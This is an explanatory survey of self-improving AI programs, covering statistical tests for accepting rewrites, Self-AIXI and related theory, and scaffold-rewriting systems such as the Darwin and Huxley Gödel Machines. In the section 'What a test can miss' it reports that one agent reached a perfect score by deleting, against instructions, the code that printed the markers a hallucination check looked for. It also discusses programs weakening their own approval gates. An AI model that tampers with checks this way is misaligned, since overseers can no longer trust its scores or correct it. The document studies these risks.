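A program could instead try a rewrite and measure the results, as programmers do. But repeated testing eventually lets bad rewrites through. If each useless rewrite has a 5 per cent chance of passing its test by luck, the chance that at least one passes in 40 independent attempts is about 87 per cent.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of this ever happening. Before attempt $k$, the program sets aside an allowance $\alpha_k$ for the chance of error, and all the allowances together may not exceed a total $\delta$. Let $H_k$ be the event that the candidate is no better than the current program, and $A_k$ the event that the program accepts it. Then

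$$P\left(\bigcup_{k\ge1}(H_k\cap A_k)\right)\le\delta$$

With $\delta=0.05$, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that all the rewrites the program accepts will improve it, however many it considers. One suitable allowance is $\alpha_k=\delta/[k(k+1)]$, which gives 2.5 per cent to the first attempt, about 0.8 per cent to the second and about 0.05 per cent to the tenth.

The proof adds up the chances of error at each attempt and requires each test to stay within its allowed chance of error, whatever happened in earlier attempts. In practice, the program should finalise the candidate before drawing the data used to test it, and then install exactly what it tested.

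One of the tests works like a series of bets. The program starts with an imaginary dollar and stakes a fraction of its money on the candidate each time the candidate is compared with the current program. If the candidate is no better, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$ dollars is at most $\alpha_k$. On the first attempt, the program accepts the candidate if the money reaches 40 dollars. If it stakes a fifth of its money each time, 21 straight wins are enough.

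A smaller allowance requires more evidence, but the increase is slow. According to a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simpler test, about 2,400 comparisons give a 90 per cent chance of accepting a candidate whose average score is 0.1 higher. The number rises to about 3,700 at the tenth attempt and about 6,300 at the thousandth. An improvement of only 0.01 would require 100 times as many comparisons in each case.

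### What the tests cost

Wu and colleagues tried several rules on a program that estimates the integrals of 36 functions. Each proposed rewrite changed how finely the program divided the range of integration. They ran each rule 2,000 times, with 40 proposals per run. The results below are for the looser of two accuracy targets.

| Rule for accepting a rewrite | Runs that accepted a non-improving rewrite | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
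|---|---|---|---|
| quick test only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| longer test, fixed 5% allowance | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| longer test, shrinking allowance | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The longer tests prevented mistakes, but they needed more than eight times as many comparisons to raise the success rate by about two points. Shrinking the allowance brought no further benefit here. At the stricter accuracy target, even the quick test made no mistakes, so the longer ones only added comparisons.

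In some simulations, the shrinking allowance was worse. When improvements were small, a program that used it accepted about 0.3 of them per run, roughly three quarters fewer than the 1.3 accepted under the fixed allowance. The share of runs with a mistaken acceptance fell from 3.95 to 0.15 per cent, but this brought little benefit because nearly all the mistakes it prevented were rewrites that made no difference.

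Wu and colleagues also tested the method on an image classifier. On 25,000 randomly drawn images, the first candidate, trained with a lower learning rate, corrected 3,941 of the current version's errors and made 954 new ones, so the system installed it. The next candidate had looked slightly better during development, but in the final test it corrected 401 errors and made 405 new ones, so the system rejected it. This was only one run with two candidates. An earlier version of the paper also reported improvements on a simulated landing task and a smaller set of images, but Wu and colleagues no longer count them as certified.

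The guarantee is much weaker than Schmidhuber's because it covers only the average score on a chosen test, not everything that would follow from the switch. A rewrite could pass the test and still make the program worse at finding its next improvement.

Like the chain of theories, this method can eventually stop allowing rewrites. Wu and colleagues prove that if a program makes at most a fixed number of win-or-lose comparisons per attempt, and its tests meet certain conditions, it will almost surely accept only finitely many rewrites. But it may avoid this limit by collecting more evidence as it goes.

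### Rewrites that damage learning

A rewrite can raise a program's current score but make it harder for the program to learn later. Suppose a program learns which numbers between −1 and 1 belong to a category by fitting a polynomial that is positive on members and negative elsewhere. Each time it rewrites itself, it raises the highest power allowed in the polynomial by one, so the fit to its examples never gets worse and often improves.

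A polynomial of degree 19 can perfectly fit any set of labels on 20 examples, even labels assigned by coin toss, so a perfect fit is no evidence of how well the program will do on new examples. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) uses the term "utility-learning tension" for the conflict between improving performance now and generalising reliably to new examples.

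Their main theorem uses the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree $d$ it is $d+1$. Let $\mathcal G_{\text{reach}}$ contain every rule that the program could come to use through the rewrites it would accept. A fixed number of examples can guarantee a required accuracy, whatever the source of the data, if and only if

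$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal G_{\text{reach}})\le K\quad\text{for some finite }K$$

The theorem applies a classical result to the family of rules a program can reach. It concerns the worst case and assumes that all examples come independently from the same unchanging source. Wang and colleagues report no experiments, and they acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well where such results give no guarantee. They prove that a program will lose its guarantee if its utility function rewards extra capacity and a suitable rewrite is always available. Even without that reward, a program that accepts rewrites that add capacity can lose the guarantee unless something enforces a limit on capacity.

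They propose that a program should accept a rewrite only if it passes two "gates". The new version must stay within a limited-capacity family of rules that the designers fix in advance, and it must beat the old one by a clear margin on separate validation data. Suppose the measured error rate of every rule in the family is within 2 percentage points of the true rate, and the designers want each rewrite to gain at least 1 point. The new version must then appear at least 5 points better, because each of the two measurements could be wrong by 2 points. If the program starts with an error rate of 30 per cent and the best rule in the family has an error rate of 10 per cent, it can accept at most 20 rewrites.

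A limit on capacity does not protect against every harmful rewrite. Wang and colleagues give the example of a program that learns where a cut-off lies among the whole numbers. The family of possible cut-off rules has a VC dimension of only 1, but the program can lose the ability to learn it by rewriting itself to run with a fixed, finite memory.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theorem to human oversight. Corrections from people are a form of training data, so a program that has damaged its ability to learn may no longer respond to them properly.

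Both methods of approval depend on a part of the system that the program must not be able to change freely. Wu and colleagues keep the test, its data and the record of allowances in a protected layer that candidates cannot rewrite, and changing that layer requires a separate argument. Wang and colleagues observe that a program may have reason to weaken the gates if they block rewrites it would otherwise prefer. The designers can fix the gates permanently, enforce them from outside, or require every new version of the gates to preserve the same limit on capacity. With the third option, something has to check that requirement too, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress.

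## Can self-improvement be understood as approaching an ideal agent?

Proofs and tests compare each new version of a program with the one before it, but neither shows where a long series of improvements leads. Hall's argument about Solomonoff's predictor and Hutter's about "sub-AIXIs" both suggest that such a series makes the program a better and better approximation of an ideal agent.

### What it means to approximate AIXI

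A program can be close to AIXI because it earns nearly as much. By AIXI's own prior, the shortfall of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V^*_\xi-V^\pi_\xi$$

where $V^*_\xi$ is the value of AIXI's policy. In the two-arm problem, the best of the six policies averages 1.3 and "always safe" averages 1.2, so "always safe" has a shortfall of 0.1. This measure ignores how a program arrives at its actions, and it depends on the prior. For the agent that gives world A a probability of only 30 per cent, the same program has no shortfall at all.

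A learning program may start badly and get closer to AIXI with experience. Its shortfall from step $t$ onwards is $V^*_\xi(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t})$, where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. If this shortfall shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, the program converges to AIXI. Past losses don't count, even those from choosing the wrong one of Hutter's two doors.

A program can also get closer to an ideal agent by computing for longer on the same history, as a route planner does when it finds an adequate route in one second and a shorter one in ten. Reflective AIXI can be approximated this way because it is limit-computable. The program gains no experience while it computes, so a planner with a poor map only gets closer to the best route on that map.

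In the MIRI interview, Orseau said approximating AIXI mainly involves finding good, simple models of the environment and planning with them. He called this a very plausible route to general AI, though he thought making it efficient would take "a number of neat ideas". But he preferred to think that an agent must learn how to model its environment, which he considered deeper.

### A fixed approximation

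In 2010, Joel Veness, Hutter and two colleagues presented MC-AIXI-CTW, a working approximation of AIXI. It replaces AIXI's impossible calculations with Monte Carlo tree search (MC) and context tree weighting (CTW).

Context tree weighting replaces induction over all programs. It predicts each bit of the history from the bits just before it. A simple hypothesis might use only the previous bit, while a more complicated one might use the last three bits in some cases and the last one in others. The method averages over all such hypotheses that use up to a chosen number of previous bits, and gives the simpler ones more weight. With a limit of five bits there are 458,330 hypotheses, but the method updates only six stored entries for each new bit instead of going through the hypotheses one by one.

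Monte Carlo tree search replaces planning over all futures. The program uses its model to simulate a limited number of futures, favouring actions that have done well so far, and averages the rewards. When a simulation goes beyond the part of the future already explored, the program picks actions at random.

The program learned several small games without knowing the rules. In one, it has to find cheese in a maze while seeing only the walls around it. In another, it stands before two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can listen for clues before opening either. It also learned to find its way around a four-by-four grid, to play a version of poker with three cards, and to exploit a biased opponent at rock, paper, scissors. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues note in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) that with enough data and computing time the program can play the maze, tiger and grid games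 optimally.

MC-AIXI-CTW gets better at a game as it collects data, but its design stays the same. If a pattern depends on something further back than the chosen depth, the program will never find it unless a person changes that depth. It also has to plan again after every percept, which Catt and colleagues call wasteful because the agent throws away the planning it did on the previous step.

### An agent that predicts its own improvements

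Some game-playing programs instead save the results of that effort. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, shogi and Go, searches for good moves and trains a neural network to predict the moves it found. The improved network then guides the next search. Catt and colleagues note that this works well in practice but theorists understood little about when it leads to optimal play. To study this, they defined Self-AIXI, an ideal agent that uses prediction where AIXI uses search.

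Self-AIXI has two mixtures. One is $\xi$, the average over possible environments that AIXI also uses. The other, $\zeta$, is an average over policies that might be its own:

$$\zeta(a_t\mid h_{<t})=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal P}\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the class of policies Self-AIXI considers, $\omega$ is the weight of each, and $\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ would take action $a_t$ given the history $h_{<t}$. Self-AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using its own actions as evidence. Suppose it gives two policies equal weight, then takes an action that had a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.3 under the other. The weights become 0.75 and 0.25. If the same situation arose again and each policy gave the action the same probability as before, Self-AIXI would expect the action with a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.6.

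To act, it looks for the best present action, on the assumption that $\zeta$ will choose all the later ones:

$$\pi_S(h_{<t}):=\arg\max_{a_t}Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t},a_t)$$

AIXI's formula maximises over every future action, while this one maximises only over the present action. Someone deciding this way whether to join a gym would consider how often she is likely to go, rather than how often she should.

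The action with the highest value is worth at least as much as the average of the actions that $\zeta$ predicts, so each choice matches or improves on the agent's expected behaviour. That choice then becomes part of the history, and the self-model learns to predict it. The agent's next improvement starts from this higher baseline.

Self-AIXI applies the same formulas in every cycle, so it learns rather than modifies its own code. But it learns about its own policy, and each improvement can lead to another. This comes close to what people hope for from self-improvement.

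### When Self-AIXI converges to AIXI

Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that for every environment $\mu$ in the class the agent considers,

$$\mathbb E^{\pi_S}_\mu\left[V^*_\xi(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h_{<t})\right]\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

The average is over the histories that Self-AIXI itself would produce in $\mu$. The proof proceeds roughly as follows.

1. Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class $\mathcal P$, so its self-model learns to predict what it does.
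2. Once the predictions are accurate, choosing the best present action gains almost nothing over what the self-model expects. If it still gained much, the agent would be taking actions that the self-model had failed to predict.
3. If changing one action at a time gains almost nothing, the policy as a whole is close to the best.

The last step needs a further assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the agent's expected shortfall after an action that it avoids may be only slightly larger than its shortfall after the actions it takes. If it is at most $1+\alpha$ times as large, and changing one action gains less than $\beta$, then the total shortfall is less than

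$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the total can be up to ten times $\beta$ when $\alpha=0$ and up to a hundred times $\beta$ when $\alpha=0.1$. Above about $\alpha=0.11$, there is no guarantee.

Catt and colleagues only conjecture that, apart from exotic cases, Self-AIXI meets this condition. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter (who also co-wrote the earlier paper) and two colleagues call the condition "technical and slightly unnatural" and note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. The later paper does justify the assumption in the first step, which Catt and colleagues had made without giving an example. It shows that one can use a reflective oracle to construct a broad class of policies that contains Self-AIXI itself.

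### What a self-model added in practice

Catt and colleagues also tested the idea by giving MC-AIXI-CTW a self-model. The original program continues its imagined futures with random actions, while the new version uses context tree weighting to predict its own actions from its past ones. Each version played each game once, for 10,000 steps, with 500 imagined futures per step. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

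| Game | Original program | With a self-model |
|---|---|---|
| cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| four-by-four grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| three-card poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| rock, paper, scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The self-model helped in the maze, tiger and grid games, but Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the other two, which are easier. The advantage makes sense because a good first move can look bad if the program assumes it will act at random afterwards.

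A single run per game is weak evidence, since luck may account for some of the difference. Both versions also used tree search, so the experiment shows that a self-model can make search more efficient but doesn't show that an agent can do without search. Both took random actions, in 20 per cent of steps at first and almost never by the end, which is an important difference from Self-AIXI, which as defined never explores at random.

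### Improving every choice, or only the choices one faces

The two-arm problem shows how self-improvement can stop too early. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.6, while the risky arm gives 1 in one world and 0 in the other, and the agent is equally likely to be in either world.

Suppose someone improves the policy "always safe" in sweeps. In each sweep, they go through every history that could occur and pick the best action for each one, assuming the previous policy will make any later choices.

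| Situation | Always safe | After one sweep | After two sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| first pull | safe | safe | risky |
| second pull, after a safe pull | safe | safe | safe |
| second pull, after the risky arm paid 1 | safe | risky | risky |
| second pull, after the risky arm paid 0 | safe | safe | safe |
| average total | 1.2 | 1.2 | **1.3** |

In the first sweep, starting with the risky arm looks like a mistake because it is worth only 1.1, with 0.5 from the first pull and 0.6 from the safe pull that would follow. But if the risky arm has just paid 1, pulling it again is better than switching, so the sweep corrects that choice. In the second sweep, starting with the risky arm is worth 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 because the policy now uses what the first pull reveals, and a third sweep changes nothing.

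The first sweep did not raise the average reward, because it corrected a choice that the agent never had to make. A test comparing average rewards would have shown no improvement and might have rejected the change, even though the gain from the second sweep depended on it.

In a game with a fixed number of steps, it takes at most that many sweeps to reach the best policy, because each sweep settles the choices one step further from the end. But with two actions and two possible percepts, each extra step roughly quadruples the number of situations, and a ten-step game has about 350,000.

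A practical agent might therefore reconsider only the choices it faces. For example, it could play the two-pull game repeatedly, in a newly drawn world each time, starting with "always safe". Before each first pull, it expects to pull the safe arm second, as it always has, so it values the safe arm at 1.2 and the risky arm at 1.1 and chooses the safe arm. Because it never sees the risky arm pay 1, it never has a reason to reconsider what it would do then, and its average stays at 1.2.

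This agent knows exactly how both arms work and correctly predicts every action it takes. It is wrong only about how well it would act in a situation it avoids, whereas an AIXI with a bad prior is wrong about the world.

Self-AIXI can get stuck in the same way. Let $q$ be the probability its self-model gives to pulling the risky arm again after a payment of 1. If it is sure it would switch to the safe arm after a payment of 0, starting with the risky arm is worth $1.1+0.2q$. This is more than 1.2 only if $q$ is above one half.

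If $q$ starts at 0.3, Self-AIXI keeps pulling the safe arm. Its games then provide no evidence about $q$, because a policy that would repeat the risky pull behaves the same as one that would not. Self-AIXI would in fact repeat the risky pull, since it always takes the best present action. The swimmer in Wyeth's "sink or swim" example stays on shore for the same reason.

The off-policy condition is meant to exclude such cases. If Self-AIXI behaved as its self-model predicts, it would lose nothing after a safe pull but 0.14 on average after a risky one. AIXI, which plans on the assumption that its later choices will be optimal, would start with the risky arm and average 1.3.

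### Acting at random to find out

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee repair the theorem by making Self-AIXI take a random action with a small probability $\tau$. This lets them drop the off-policy condition, because the agent occasionally tries every action and its self-model learns what the agent does after each one. They still assume that the agent's policy is among those it considers.

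With $\tau=0.1$ in the repeated two-arm game, the agent picks the wrong arm by chance in 5 per cent of pulls. While it still prefers the safe arm, about one game in 40 starts with a risky pull that pays 1. The agent then usually pulls the risky arm again, and its self-model learns to predict this. Once $q$ is high enough, the agent starts with the risky arm on purpose, and its average payoff rises to about 1.27. This is 0.03 below the best policy's average because the agent still sometimes acts at random.

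In general, the agent's value eventually stays within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in its actual environment, where $\varepsilon$ depends on $\tau$. As with other guarantees of this kind, the agent may still enter a trap while it explores.

Kim and Lee also propose an agent, AIQI, that has no model of its environment. It directly predicts how much reward will follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, again with some random exploration. With a discount factor of 0.9 and suitable settings for the rest of the agent, acting at random in one step out of 1,000 is enough for AIQI to stay within 0.1 of the best value.

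AIQI's predictions depend on the behaviour it has observed. Suppose it learned the two-arm game by watching a player whose second pull is always safe. In those games, starting with the risky arm averages 1.1 and starting with the safe arm averages 1.2, so AIQI would start with the safe arm, which is worse under optimal play. Kim and Lee prove that an agent of this kind can fail to learn the best policy from someone else's history even when the history contains enough information. AIXI would learn it in any such case. An agent that improves its own policy may therefore have to generate its own experience.

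### A different ideal for limited agents

All these agents have unlimited time to compute their mixtures. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has sketched a different ideal, the metacognitive agent, which must learn about computation as well as the world.

The agent consists of a core, which does the learning, and an envelope, a computer on which the core can run programs. To the core, running a program is an action and the output is an observation. Before running a program, the core can have beliefs about the output, much as a logical inductor can have beliefs about a distant digit of π. Kosoy requires these beliefs to be only weakly consistent, because full consistency would rule out every incorrect answer and the core would have to know all the outputs in advance.

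She judges such an agent by its regret, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start. One possible standard would require the agent to do as well as if it already knew the output of every program, so it would have to decrypt RSA messages immediately, as AIXI would. Kosoy says that this requirement is typically infeasible and leads to AIXI-like agents.

One could also ask only that an agent achieve what is possible without the envelope. This standard is easier to meet, but an agent could meet it without ever learning to use its computer well. Kosoy's standard is between these two. If a routine quickly factors the numbers that matter, and the core can learn this from experience, then the core should learn to use the routine.

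Kosoy describes self-improvement as "recursive metalearning". Each hypothesis comes with its own prior over more detailed hypotheses, and the agent should use that prior if the hypothesis is true. For example, a codebreaker who discovers that a text is in Spanish can stop trying French words. An agent that learns a useful hypothesis should also learn to use it in whatever it learns next. A program can also represent a belief, so the agent can consider the hypothesis that a certain program's conclusions are true, and rely on the program if the evidence supports that hypothesis.

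None of this requires the core's code to change. The programs it runs on the envelope can keep improving, just as a fixed interpreter can run a program that rewrites itself. But Kosoy's proposal gives more detail about what such an agent should achieve than about how to build one. For some simple cases, she suggests only that an efficient algorithm probably exists.

If Kosoy is right, AIXI is a poor goal for a limited program, because coming close to it requires answers no real computer could work out in time. Her ideal, like bounded optimality, requires only what the agent's resources allow.

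### Do real systems converge towards AIXI?

Wyeth and the other founders of AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation announced in 2026, believe that real agents that keep learning and plan over long periods "converge towards some version of AIXI as they become increasingly powerful". If they are right, conclusions about AIXI and its variants should also hold for future AI systems.

The founders say the claim needs a more rigorous basis. They don't know how to model an agent that reasons about itself while it improves, or how limits on computation and model size affect the agent's preference for simple hypotheses. They also ask how an ideal predictor should rescale the universal prior's probabilities, which add up to less than 1, and whether some limit-computable predictor is better than Solomonoff's.

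For now, Wyeth also holds the more modest view that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problems of making a superintelligence safe. This could be true even if no real system ever came close to AIXI.

A commenter on the announcement found it plausible that theorists can define a series of agents that converges to something like AIXI. But the commenter saw little reason to believe that AI systems will converge to something like AIXI as developers train them, by the usual methods, to do more over longer periods. This is because AIXI solves a different problem. It aims to maximise reward, while developers use reward as a signal of the behaviour they want.

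Developers first train a system to predict large amounts of data. They then reward its performance in separate episodes, where they can judge the results fairly easily and the system has little chance to tamper with the reward. The commenter expects developers to move to longer tasks only if the reward signal keeps working. A system that programmed a delusion box to reward itself, as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent does, would be useless to them.

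The commenter is right that convergence in theory doesn't settle what training will produce. The theorems about Self-AIXI and AIQI concern agents with unlimited computation and a fixed rule for choosing actions, not neural networks that people train, test and sometimes discard. But developers can reject only the failures they notice. AIXI Labs predicts convergence but does not intend to encourage it, and one of its members replied in the same discussion that it would, if anything, advise against training language models to be more like AIXI.

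Another reply on behalf of the organisation called large language models the "best known AIXI approximation". They resemble part of MC-AIXI-CTW, since they predict each piece of text from what came before, as context tree weighting does with bits. But AIXI also chooses actions to maximise reward, and the reply didn't specify in what sense a language model approximates this.

A sceptic raised this problem in an older online debate about AIXI, arguing that because AIXI is by definition the best possible agent, one can describe any work on general AI as an approximation of it, but only in the useless sense that a hot-air balloon is an approach to landing on the Moon. Leike and Hutter gave this complaint some support by showing that even "do nothing" is almost optimal under a suitable prior. Calling a system an approximation of "some version of AIXI" therefore conveys very little unless one also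 specifies the prior and the size of the shortfall.

Someone in that debate objected that a balloon could not reach the Moon even in theory, because hot air stops rising once it is no lighter than the surrounding air. This suggests that it is more useful to ask whether a self-improving system's progress has a limit of this kind. The agent that reconsiders only the choices it faces has such a limit at 1.2, even though every pull it makes is the best by its own estimate.

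## What have practical self-improving systems achieved?

Since 2023, researchers have built programs that use large language models to rewrite their own code, and some have more than doubled their scores on programming tests. Most of these programs rewrite the scaffold, the code that gives the language model instructions and tools and processes its answers, but leave the model itself unchanged. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is useful, whereas all of these programs try the rewrite and measure the result instead.

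### Early systems

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) dates early work on explicit self-improvement to 1987, when Schmidhuber described learning systems that generate and evaluate modified versions of themselves. The success-story algorithm followed in 1996. At each checkpoint, it undid any series of self-modifications that had not led to a higher long-term rate of reward.

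STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), was one of the first systems to rewrite a scaffold. It used one program to improve others, and revised that program based on how good the results were. A year later, Gödel Agent used a single program both to solve tasks and to modify itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it modified itself by "monkey patching", which means replacing parts of a program while it runs. SICA, a coding agent from 2025, could edit all of its own code. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how SICA tested each version and used the best one so far to make the next change.

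### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with a simple coding agent, a program that receives a folder of code and a description of a problem and edits the files to solve it. The agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. They did not retrain its language model during the experiment. Improving such an agent is itself a programming task, so they assumed that getting better at programming would also make an agent better at improving itself.

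The machine keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the original. It then repeats four steps.

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Have another language model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task the parent failed and propose a general improvement.
3. Have the parent make this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

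A new agent does not have to beat its parent to enter the archive. Its score only affects how often it becomes a parent itself. The chance of choosing agent $i$ is proportional to

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four such children has a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30 per cent but has no children has a weight of 0.12, so the machine is slightly more likely to choose it.

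This tolerance for weak agents proved useful. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that line of descent. In the two-arm problem, too, the first sweep of changes gained nothing but made the second worthwhile. Many rewrites failed, however, and in the main run only 51.3 per cent of the new agents could still edit code.

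The agents could not change the language model, the tests or the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Schmidhuber's complaint about "hardwired" search therefore also applies to this machine, although Zhang and colleagues suggest making the search editable in future.

The machine ran for 80 rewrites on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot contains shorter exercises in several programming languages. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark. On the 50 Polyglot exercises used during the run, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent. We would expect a smaller gain on the full benchmark, because choosing the agent with the best score on 50 exercises favours luck as well as ability.

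The improvements were mostly sensible engineering. For example, agents gained a tool for replacing a particular passage instead of overwriting the whole file. They also began attempting a task several times and using a language model to choose the best attempt. This takes more computation per task, and the better agents generally cost more to run. The SWE-bench run itself took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

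### What a test can miss

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in which the language model sometimes wrote out a command and a made-up result without running anything. To detect this, they had the agent's code print special markers whenever it used a tool, and checked whether the model imitated those markers in its own text.

One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements. Another scored 2.0 after only two rewrites by deleting the code that printed the markers the check looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone. The check then found nothing, although the model could still invent results. A proof that the rewrite would raise the score would not have prevented this, because the score did rise.

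The main results have weaknesses too. When o1 proposed improvements for SWE-bench, its instructions included the private tests for the failed task. Zhang and colleagues inspected the rewrites and found no sign that agents had copied solutions from the tests.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Memorisation alone does not easily explain a rise from 20 to 50 per cent, since the same frozen model did the tasks before and after. But a better scaffold might help a model use what it has memorised, so the gain on unfamiliar problems could be smaller.

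### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that solves many tasks is not necessarily good at producing better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses parents by the results of their whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. For agent $a$ it calculates

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tasks solved in the clade of }a}{\text{tasks attempted in the clade of }a}$$

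CMP stands for "clade-metaproductivity", where a clade is an agent together with its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 8 of 40, so its clade solves 14 of 50, or 28 per cent. Another agent solves 4 of 10, but its descendants solve 24 of 40, so its clade solves 56 per cent. The machine usually selects the second agent as a parent, with some randomness so that it keeps exploring.

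As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrite their scaffolds while the language model and the search procedure stay fixed. The new machine also saves time by choosing after each task whether to continue testing an existing agent or create another, so it can stop testing unpromising agents early.

Wang and colleagues compared three methods from the same starting agent, which solved 40 per cent of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. Their machine reached 56.7 per cent, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 and SICA 50.0, although SICA ran into repeated errors less than halfway through. These gaps are only two tasks each. The difference in computing time was clearer, with their machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, their machine raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent.

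They also proved that a machine with access to the true CMP of every agent could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. But the theorem assumes that proofs use no resources, tests are repeatable and only the final agent's score matters. The original Gödel machine runs only once, earns rewards throughout that run and uses up part of it searching for proofs, so the theorem leaves out much of what makes the machine difficult to build.

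### Successors in 2026

Other researchers have changed different parts of the search. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that in Hyperagents, the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, which combines different branches of the archive, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which improves a reviewer alongside the coding agent.

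Some of the largest reported gains come from *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Earlier machines usually based each rewrite on one failed attempt at one task. This one can also compare an agent's attempts at two different tasks, or its attempt at one task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch. The agent then looks for a general lesson and applies it to its own code.

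A simple model shows why comparing failures could help. Suppose a task depends on five parts of an agent, exactly one of which is faulty. After one failure, a random guess at the faulty part is right one time in five. If the same fault makes the agent fail a second task that shares only two of those parts, a random guess between those two is right half the time.

Liu and colleagues gave their new machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine the same frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the same budget of 200 task attempts and 24 rewrites. On a subset of Polyglot, the starting agent scored 50.8 per cent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9 and the new machine 93.2. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the scores were 68.3, 73.3 and 78.3, in the same order. On a subset of the harder SWE-bench Pro, the scaffold the new machine developed on Polyglot raised the score from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent, while the Huxley-Gödel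 Machine's lowered it to 13.3.

Because the experiments were expensive, Liu and colleagues could repeat few of them. When they removed the comparison between branches, the score on Polyglot fell to 74.6, below that of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes no comparisons. Luck may therefore account for several points. Their main experiments also omit the other 2026 successors, so it is unclear which machine is best.

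### How much comes from rewriting oneself?

Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine, each with one feature removed. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| full machine | **50.0** | **38.0** |
| the starting agent makes every rewrite | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| the best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
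| no archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

In one version of the experiment, the starting agent made every rewrite, so no agent could use its own improvements to make the next one. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. About three fifths of the improvement therefore did not depend on the rewriter getting better. Removing the archive eliminated nearly all of the gain, so in these experiments a good search mattered more than a self-improving rewriter.

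The remaining two fifths may overstate the benefit of self-improvement. Each version made the same number of rewrites, but on SWE-bench the full machine cost $22,000 and the versions with a fixed rewriter or no archive cost about $10,000 each. A fixed rewriter with twice the money might have done better, though its progress was already slowing. On Polyglot, the ten-point difference is only five tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran the full machine three times there, and it averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, but they report no repeats for the restricted versions.

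They also put different language models into the original and rewritten scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Language model | Original scaffold | Rewritten scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2 | 30.7 |
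| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

On SWE-bench, the newer Claude model was no better than the older one in the original scaffold, but much better in the rewritten one. On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with either Claude model at the start would have produced a higher score than all 80 rewrites did. The rewritten scaffold then added only about one point. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, which seems right for SWE-bench but doubtful for Polyglot.

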